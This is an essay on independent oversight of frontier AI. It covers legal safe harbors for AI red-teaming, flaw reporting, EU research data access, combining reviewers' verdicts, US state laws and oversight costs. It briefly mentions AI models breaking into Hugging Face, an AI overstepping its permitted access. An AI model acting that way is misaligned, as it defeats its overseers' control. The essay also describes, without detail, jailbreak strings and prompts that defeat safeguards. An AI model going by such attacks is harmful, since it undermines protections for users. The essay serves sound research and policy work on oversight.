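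The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Copyright Office must consult, supported an exemption modelled on the one for security research. It thought section 1201 would not apply to most of the research, but it believed some prompts might break the law and found the researchers' accounts of a chilling effect convincing. The Office recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress agreed. According to the decision in the Federal Register (2024), the Office thought the harm came from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption from copyright law would not fix. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the refusal was not a judgement on the research itself.

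Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that the Copyright Office also said common techniques, such as writing prompts to defeat safeguards or opening a new account after a suspension, do not by themselves violate section 1201 of the DMCA. *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA* (Alger, 2024) reports that Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, welcomed this because companies had often used the DMCA against security researchers. A court could disagree, and both techniques may still break a developer's terms.

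The Office seems right about the main obstacle, because an exemption would have given Southen a defence in court, but Midjourney could still have closed his accounts. The Office suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* lists ten groups of requests for new or expanded exemptions in the next round, which is under way. The first comments are due on 7 December 2026 and the last in March 2027. The Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the exemption for security research should continue until October 2030.

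### What happened in software security

Security researchers faced a similar dispute earlier. In a 2016 survey by a working group convened by the NTIA, 60% of researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. Several changes have since reduced that threat. Many organisations now publish disclosure policies that say which systems outsiders may test, how to report a flaw and when they may publish it. Others run bug bounties, which pay for each valid report.

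In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-misuse charges over good-faith security research. The policy covers only researchers who avoid harming people and use what they learn mainly to improve security, so it would not cover someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies.

There is good evidence that inviting outsiders brings in useful reports. In spring 2016 the US Defense Department let more than 1,400 registered hackers test five public websites for under four weeks. Over 250 of them submitted a report, and the department confirmed 138 separate vulnerabilities. The programme cost about $150,000, or roughly $1,100 per vulnerability. Defense Secretary Ash Carter estimated that hiring a firm to do similar work would have cost more than $1 million.

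Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) studied three years of bounties for vulnerabilities in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Outsiders who received bounties found about a quarter of the vulnerabilities fixed in each browser, and each programme cost less than $600,000 over the three years. The browser makers' own staff missed many flaws that outsiders found, despite having strong incentives and full access to the code.

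These results show that bounties work when researchers also have permission to test, but not how much the permission achieved by itself. The effect of the 2022 policy is especially hard to isolate because the Supreme Court had narrowed the computer-misuse law the year before, and because nobody can count the studies that researchers were too afraid to begin.

AI flaws also differ from software bugs. An engineer can usually reproduce a bug, fix the code and check that the fix works. A model may give a dangerous answer in one attempt out of fifty, and training it to refuse one wording of a request may leave many others that still work. People also disagree about whether some outputs are faults at all. A bounty for finding bias would need someone to judge the reports, and if that judge worked for the developer, researchers would learn to report only the kinds of bias the developer recognised.

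*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) points out that Congress has encouraged bounties and legal protection for security research, but not yet for AI safety research. Extending that protection would take few resources, and experience in software security suggests it would lead outside researchers to report faults that internal teams miss, though how many is much less certain.

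### Reporting a flaw that several models share

A researcher who finds a serious fault in an AI model may not know whom to tell. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard report for AI flaws, which would list the system and version, how to reproduce the problem, and who might be harmed. It also proposes that developers accept reports about a wide range of flaws under published rules and provide a safe harbor for the people who send them.

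The paper also proposes a central body to pass reports to everyone affected. Such a body would help because one attack can often defeat models from several companies. In 2023, researchers found strings of apparent nonsense that broke the safeguards of models they could download, and the same strings often worked on closed models from other developers. Telling only one developer would leave the other companies and their customers exposed. Software security has used coordinating centres for this since the late 1980s.

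A central body would help oversight bodies find common causes of failure, because it could notice when separate reports describe the same weakness. It could also become a common cause itself, because if its staff wrongly dismissed a report, none of the developers would hear about it. Researchers should therefore remain free to contact developers and regulators directly. The body would also hold working attacks that criminals would like to steal.

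### Access to platform data under European law

Researchers who are protected from lawsuits and account suspension can test a model, but they still can't see what happens to millions of other users. Chatbot conversations are private, unlike most social media posts, so outsiders can't collect them from the web. The European Union's Digital Services Act provides the most developed legal route to such data, although lawmakers designed it for online platforms and search engines.

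Article 40 applies to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. It lets researchers, including those at non-profit groups, use data that is publicly accessible on the service, and it lets vetted researchers request internal data as well. The Commission set out the procedure for these requests in a delegated act adopted in July 2025, and vetted researchers could apply from 29 October that year.

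Suppose researchers at a Dutch university want to know whether the AI-written answers in Google Search give dangerous medical advice. An application would go through these steps:

- The researchers apply through an online portal, either to the regulator in Ireland, where Google has its European base, or to the Dutch regulator, which would make an initial assessment for the Irish one.
- They show that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and will publish their results free of charge. They also disclose who funds the project.
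- They explain why they need the data to study a systemic risk in the EU, which in this case is a risk to public health. A request for every search by every user would fail this test, while a sample of medical queries and answers might pass.
- If the Irish regulator agrees, it sends Google a reasoned request. Google has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets.
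- Google must propose an alternative, and the regulator has 15 days to decide. The researchers might then have to work in a secure computing environment from which they can take only their results.

The regulator makes the final decision at each stage, so a company can't reject a study just because the findings might embarrass it. The delegated act also gives examples of data that researchers could request, including the results of pre-release tests of new features, which a researcher with only a user account would never see.

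The data still come from the company, which can get them wrong. In 2021, Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to academics studying misinformation left out about half of its American users. A researcher at the University of Urbino noticed the error by comparing the data with a report Facebook had published for another purpose. Careful, independent teams using the dataset could all have drawn the same wrong conclusion. Regulators should therefore have the right to check a sample of the data against the company's own systems.

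The Commission has shown that it will enforce access to public data, the easier kind. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the Digital Services Act. One of the three violations was obstructing researchers' access to public data, partly through terms of service that banned them from collecting it automatically. The fine also covered X's blue checkmarks and advertising records, so it is weak evidence of how heavily the Commission would punish a refusal to share internal data.

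Whether an AI service falls under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) depends on how the company offers it. AI features inside a designated platform or search engine can be covered. In January 2026, the Commission opened a DSA investigation into risks from Grok, the AI model built into X. A chatbot that searches the web could qualify as a search engine, and OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025. But a model sold to businesses through an API is neither a platform nor a search engine, regardless of its risks. The AI Act covers such models but gives outside researchers no equivalent right to data.

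### Protection and misuse

Developers worry that criminals could pose as researchers. Someone asking how to make a nerve agent could claim to be testing safeguards, and a company that had promised not to suspend researchers might hesitate to act.

This worry is a weak argument against the legal safe harbor, which would protect only people who followed the rules and could later justify their actions in court. Anything already illegal would stay illegal, and a breach-of-contract claim is unlikely to deter a criminal anyway. The worry is more serious for the technical safe harbor, because suspension can stop someone before they do harm. If a reviewer discovers bad faith a month later, the person will already have the harmful instructions.

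Longpre and colleagues would therefore let trusted organisations, such as universities, approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would get its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. Developers could match the checks to the danger:

| Access | Who gets it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The public model with its normal safeguards | Anyone | None in advance; an independent appeal after a suspension |
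| Fewer automatic suspensions | Researchers whom a trusted organisation approves | A short review of the person and the project |
| Weakened safeguards in fields such as biological weapons | Named specialists | A full review, secure premises and monitoring |

A large developer could afford to review appeals. If it suspended 10,000 accounts a month for seeking forbidden answers and a tenth of the users claimed to be researchers, it would have 1,000 appeals to read. At half an hour each, that would take 500 hours a month, or about three full-time staff.

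Vetting can also narrow the range of questions researchers ask. Southen is an artist, and a scheme run by universities might have turned him away. He could not get internal data under Article 40 without joining a research organisation. An organisation that is responsible for misuse by its researchers has a reason to reject unusual people and provocative projects.

A large group of outside researchers can be more likely to find a fault than a smaller, better-qualified group. If 200 people search independently and each has a 1% chance of finding the fault, the chance that all of them miss it is 13%. If vetting leaves 20 better-qualified people, each with a 5% chance, that figure rises to 36%. Each of the 20 would need nearly a 10% chance to match the larger group. Real researchers read the same papers, so their searches are not fully independent and both groups would probably do worse. Vetting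 therefore seems justified for tests that could produce dangerous information, but a poor requirement for testing whether a chatbot flatters users or an image generator copies films.

### What outsiders still can't see

Even with full legal protection, researchers can test only the products that a company lets them use. They can't examine an unreleased model or watch how the company's own staff use its agents. No safe harbor would have let an outsider observe OpenAI's models before they broke into Hugging Face. Finding problems in these settings requires evaluators inside the company or employees who report what they see.

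Outsiders also struggle to explain faults in products they can use. When a service refuses a request, outsiders may not know whether the model declined, a separate filter blocked the question, or the website cut off the answer. A developer can change any of these components overnight, so a second team may fail to reproduce a real fault. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding about one version should not automatically apply to the next. Developers could make outside research much more useful by telling users when a model changes and keeping old versions available for a fixed period.

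## What separate oversight costs

Each design described so far lets another body call on the developer's documents, staff and time. An extra body can also stop a safe model by mistake. Whether its independence is worth these drawbacks depends largely on how a government or company combines the bodies' verdicts.

### How verdicts combine

Suppose four reviewers examine every new model. Each misses 20% of dangerous models and objects to 5% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. (The figures are invented.)

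| Rule | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer can block | 0.16% | 18.5% |
| Two must object | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| Three must object | 18.1% | 0.05% |
| One approval is enough | 59% | Under 0.001% |
| Any of these rules, with four identical reviewers | 20% | 5% |

When any one of the four reviewers can block a release, a dangerous model passes only if all four miss it, which happens 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴). But a safe model passes only if all four clear it, which happens 81.5% of the time. When one approval is enough, the developer can try each reviewer until one approves. A dangerous model is then blocked only if all four catch it, which happens 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so 59% pass.

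Four identical reviewers would let through only 20% of dangerous models, because a developer refused by one would gain nothing by asking the others. Making reviewers' misses less correlated therefore helps when each reviewer can block a model, but does harm when the developer needs only one approval. Suppose half of each reviewer's misses come from a common cause, as in the first section's example. Then 10% of dangerous models get past four reviewers who can each block, and 44% get past if one approval is enough. Making the misses independent, with each reviewer still missing 20%, would cut the 10% to 0.16% but raise the 44% to 59%.

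Giving every reviewer a veto is not always the best choice. If 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, individual vetoes stop only one or two more of them than a rule requiring two objections, but also stop about 163 more safe models. Individual vetoes are worth having only if releasing a dangerous model does at least 127 times as much harm as stopping a safe one. That may well be true of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, since a mistaken objection usually means a delay, but it is unlikely to be true of a chatbot that flatters its users.

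Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes American proposals that differ on what a reviewer's objection would do. Under the Great American AI Act draft, an independent verification organization that found an imminent threat would notify the attorneys general of the US and participating states, who could ask a court to intervene. A framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would let the government block a model that outside assessors judged too risky. OpenAI's proposal would give the government only an advisory role. A developer could then ignore the objections of even four excellent reviewers.

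### What governments ask of one developer

Three American states now have laws on frontier AI. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compares what the laws require of large frontier developers. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
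| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Share of the state's administrative costs | No | No | Yes |
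| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The three laws otherwise overlap heavily. Each requires a published safety framework, a transparency report for every new model, and a quarterly summary of the risks from the developer's own use of its models. Each also gives the developer 24 hours to warn the authorities of an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer could write one framework, use it in all three states and report every incident within 72 hours. KPMG suggests the laws could become a national standard in practice.

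The EU's rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law, including large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights, according to CSIS's think-tank report *Toward a Federal Framework*. The rules also let officials add smaller models that pose a systemic risk. Developers can follow the EU's Code of Practice or show compliance another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Some of this work duplicates what the states require, but a European evaluation for manipulation could find a fault that no state requires developers to look for.

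Compulsory assessments could also multiply. If Congress passed the FRONTIER AI Act and left the Illinois law in place, one developer would face three a year. These would overlap only in part, because the Illinois auditors check whether a company meets the law's requirements for its safety framework, while Fathom argues that IVOs should test the models themselves.

### Estimates of the cost

Published estimates mostly cover paperwork. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put the cost of meeting a strict draft of the Act at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model, or at most $13.4 million for a $1 billion model. These figures call for caution because The Future Society was arguing for tougher rules than negotiators were then considering, although it described its assumptions as very conservative. They also predate the final Act.

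*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines an American proposal for quarterly reports on advanced models and large computing clusters. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, called this estimate far too low. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company.

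Rinehart also asked three chatbots to estimate the work, and their first-year estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. These are guesses, as he largely accepts, but official estimates can be far off too. He cites government auditors who found one paperwork estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. Even the highest chatbot estimate is only about seven months of one person's work, which a company with $500 million in revenue can easily afford.

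Evaluations take more money and staff time than reports. The six-day investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in computing credits, and Apollo is placing six people at OpenAI for four months. Suppose four oversight bodies each sent a team of that size, and each assessor took up a quarter of one employee's time. The developer would lose the equivalent of six full-time employees for four months and would also have to provide secure rooms, laptops and escorts. For the largest companies, staff time is likely to be a bigger problem than money, because the engineers who can explain a monitoring system are often the ones who would otherwise be fixing it, and a company may have only a few of them.

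Delay may be a bigger drawback. AEF-1 says that an evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. At that length, four evaluations in a row would take 16 weeks, while Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading developers. Running all four at once would take four weeks, if the developer could support them.

Duplication also takes up the time of scarce evaluators. If four teams repeat the same tests on one company's model, they have less time for other companies' models.

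### Banks with alternating supervisors

Two supervisors can apply the same rules and still reach systematically different conclusions. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares the ratings that American state and federal supervisors gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010.

Most of these banks were examined every 12 or 18 months, alternately by the state supervisor and a federal one (the Federal Reserve or the FDIC). Examiners rated each bank from 1 (best) to 5 after reviewing six areas, including capital, loans and management. A schedule largely fixed whose turn it was, so federal examiners were no more likely than state ones to arrive when a bank was in trouble. Any consistent difference between their ratings therefore had to come from the supervisors.

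Federal supervisors made 62% of the downgrades and 45% of the upgrades, so the average bank's rating worsened and improved as the supervisors took turns. The gap between supervisors was widest for management, the area that leaves examiners most room for judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits after a federal examination, and some of these changes began up to six months before the examiners arrived.

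The gap alone doesn't show that the harsher ratings were correct, as the state supervisors' association, CSBS (2012), pointed out in response to an earlier draft of the study. CSBS also objected that the study was not comparing independent judgements, because state and federal examiners share their findings and often join each other's examinations. That may strengthen the result, since cooperation would tend to bring the ratings together, and supervisors working separately might have differed more.

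Some evidence suggests that the state supervisors were too lenient. Bank failures were more common in states where the gap was larger, and banks with a past gap one standard deviation larger were 40% more likely to get into severe trouble later. These are correlations, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that they could not easily establish whether the leniency was harmful overall. In 2013 they wrote that inconsistency "adversely impacts" regulation, but in the version they published in 2014 they wrote only that it "may" do so.

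State supervisors were more lenient mainly where they had reason to worry about the local economy, especially unemployment, and where they lacked money and skilled staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking.

Before alternation, both supervisors examined the banks in every cycle. Congress encouraged the change in 1994 to reduce paperwork. The banks that began alternating had lower expenses than similar banks that stayed under federal supervision throughout, but they also got better ratings, held slightly less capital and reported fewer bad loans. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as weaker supervision. Their interpretation assumes that the stricter supervisor's view had prevailed when both examined a bank together.

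AI overseers could easily disagree widely, since METR alone got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same test runs. Having overseers take turns would save money, but each new verdict would replace the last. Suppose a strict overseer catches 80% of faults and a lenient one catches 50%, independently of each other. They catch 90% if both work every year, but an average of 65% if they alternate years. If a regulator makes overseers take turns, an objection should stand until the developer has answered it, even if the next overseer is satisfied.

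### Shopping for an approval

The European market in medical devices shows how letting companies choose their overseer can go wrong. A company that wants to sell a hip implant in the EU needs a certificate from a notified body, which is usually a private organisation that a national government has designated. The company chooses and pays the notified body, and a certificate from any notified body lets it sell throughout the EU. In 2012, journalists from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph posed as the makers of an invented hip implant with flaws like those of a real implant that had been recalled. A Slovak notified body was prepared to approve it.

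One undercover investigation can't show how often companies got dangerous devices approved this way. The better-known scandal over breast implants from the French company Poly Implant Prothèse is weaker evidence of forum shopping. The company filled implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid the silicone before its notified body's announced visits. Another notified body that announced its visits might have missed the fraud too.

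To limit forum shopping, EU rules that have applied since May 2021 bar medical device manufacturers from asking two notified bodies for the same assessment at the same time. Manufacturers must also disclose earlier refusals and withdrawn applications. Governments also vet notified bodies more strictly, which has left fewer of them to do more demanding work. In 2023 the EU gave the makers of many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates, partly because it feared shortages.

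AI developers would have similar opportunities if they could choose among licensed IVOs. Suppose four IVOs miss 10%, 15%, 20% and 35% of dangerous models. On average they miss 20%, but a developer that knows their reputations can go straight to the one that misses 35%. A rule that makes developers disclose refusals would not prevent this, because a developer whose model is approved by the first IVO it tries has no refusals to disclose.

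Supporters of IVOs argue, according to AI Frontiers, that private verifiers understand the technology better than a government agency and that competition pushes them to keep their standards current. Gillian Hadfield developed the IVO model with colleagues at Fathom. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), she also argues that nobody yet knows how to test an AI model thoroughly enough to call it safe, and that a licensed market would attract the investment and talent to find out.

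Competition could do this if IVOs won work by finding faults that others missed, but they are less likely to win it that way if developers are the customers. Fathom itself thinks that a competitive market suits voluntary checks better than the compulsory ones it wants for catastrophic risks. It also reports that Anthropic's framework includes safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators.

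### Ways to reduce the burden

Several remedies would reduce duplication or prevent forum shopping, and they differ in how much independence they sacrifice.

| Remedy | What it saves or prevents | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Shared raw evidence, separate judgement | Repeated requests for the same records | Every reviewer misses what the shared evidence leaves out |
| One access portal | Repeated security checks and applications | Little, unless its operator can block or filter requests |
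| Random assignment | Forum shopping | The chance to pick the best-qualified reviewer |
| A rule for resolving conflicts | Deadlock between reviewers | Some independence, if reviewers write to please whoever decides |
| Full checks only above a risk threshold | Work on low-risk systems | Second opinions on everything below the threshold |

Sharing evidence probably saves the most staff time, since the developer would produce its logs and documents only once. Each reviewer should keep its draft conclusions private until all have reported. Because the shared records may omit something, at least one body should also have the time and legal power to collect its own evidence.

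A single portal could check assessors' security arrangements once and let them all in. An independent organisation should run it, because a developer that could see every request would learn what the overseers were investigating. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority that would make binding decisions in disputes over access. This would stop a developer from stalling four bodies separately. But if the authority wrongly ruled that a certain kind of record was irrelevant, all four bodies would lose access to it.

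Random assignment helped make pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest. With the four unequal IVOs above, it would reduce the share of dangerous models that pass from 35% to 20%. It saves work only indirectly, by making it less risky to rely on one reviewer instead of several.

A rule for resolving conflicts can also reduce false alarms without losing much protection. In the earlier example, four reviewers each miss 20% of dangerous models and object to 5% of safe ones. Suppose two or more objections block a release, while a single objection sends the model to a fifth reviewer, equally good and independent, who decides. Then 0.7% of dangerous models pass and 2.3% of safe ones are stopped. Only about 17% of safe models would need the fifth reviewer. The fifth reviewer should examine the model before reading the other reports, or it may side with the majority.

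Kalkar and colleagues would send disputed findings to a panel that had no part in the original evaluation, and keep unresolved disagreements visible in the record. Keeping them visible matters because a compromise report could hide one reviewer's correct warning. But if the same small panel settled every dispute, its blind spots would become a common cause of failure.

Thresholds already limit many rules to the largest developers. According to the think tank interface, the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice expected its safety chapter to cover only 5 to 15 companies at any time. Kalkar and colleagues would decide whether a system needs an independent evaluation based partly on how people use it. The same model might need one if it screens job applicants but not if it drafts emails.

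Of these remedies, a threshold reduces independence the most for the systems it excludes. If every overseer uses the same threshold, none of them will check a dangerous system that falls below it. Revenue and training costs are also rough guides to danger, since a small company could modify an existing model to help with cyberattacks. The EU's power to designate smaller models is a sensible safeguard, and regulators could also fully check a few randomly chosen systems below the threshold.

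### Federal preemption

Congress could reduce duplication more drastically through preemption, which would override state laws and perhaps leave one federal regulator in charge. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. CSIS reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended a light national law that would override existing and future state AI laws.

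There is a good case for a single regulator. A model is the same in New York as in Illinois, so evaluating it separately in each state may add little. Few people can evaluate frontier models well, and one federal agency could bring them together more easily than several state offices could. A national agency can also handle classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. In the study of bank supervisors, the state supervisors were softer partly because they lacked money and staff, which also offers some support for a single regulator. Developers would have one set of deadlines to meet and would receive one decision.

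Congress has not yet passed a law to replace the states' AI laws, so preempting them now would remove their requirements altogether, not just the overlap between them. States have also tried ideas that Congress has not. Illinois was the first to require outside audits of frontier developers, after legislators had dropped similar duties from the New York and California bills. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which might have prevented the Illinois experiment. CSIS argues that such trials should inform a federal law, but the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, so Congress can't yet learn from them whether compulsory audits work.

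The claim that state laws form an unmanageable patchwork also looks exaggerated for frontier AI, because the three laws have so much in common. The claim would be stronger if many more states passed laws with different definitions, or if each state required its own audit.

A single regulator would also be a common cause of failure. In 2026 political officials were able to stop most of the American testing centre's reports, and a sole federal regulator could be just as exposed. Federal supervisors can also be lenient. CSBS points to an exchange at the FDIC in November 2008, when the OCC gave Citigroup a middling rating of 3 for liquidity although the group's national banks were close to running out of cash. The head of the OCC explained that the rating took into account an expected government rescue. Sheila Bair, then chair of the FDIC, objected that her agency did not rate other banks that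 way. CSBS was defending its members, but the exchange is a good example of one overseer challenging another. Both agencies were federal, so the example supports having several regulators more than having state ones.

Congress could remove most duplicate paperwork without leaving every decision to one regulator. All three state laws already let developers follow federal rules on incident reports instead if those rules are at least as strict. A federal law could extend this to safety frameworks and audits, while letting states read the full reports, order further tests and go to court. The draft Great American AI Act includes part of this arrangement. Attorneys general in participating states would receive IVOs' warnings and could act on them, though the Act would also override some state laws.

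States that relied on federally licensed IVOs would share those IVOs' blind spots, which is why the power to order further tests matters. The states would still make their own decisions, so no federal official could choose to ignore a warning on behalf of them all. Developers that sell in Europe would still have to satisfy the European Commission, whose rules Congress can't override.
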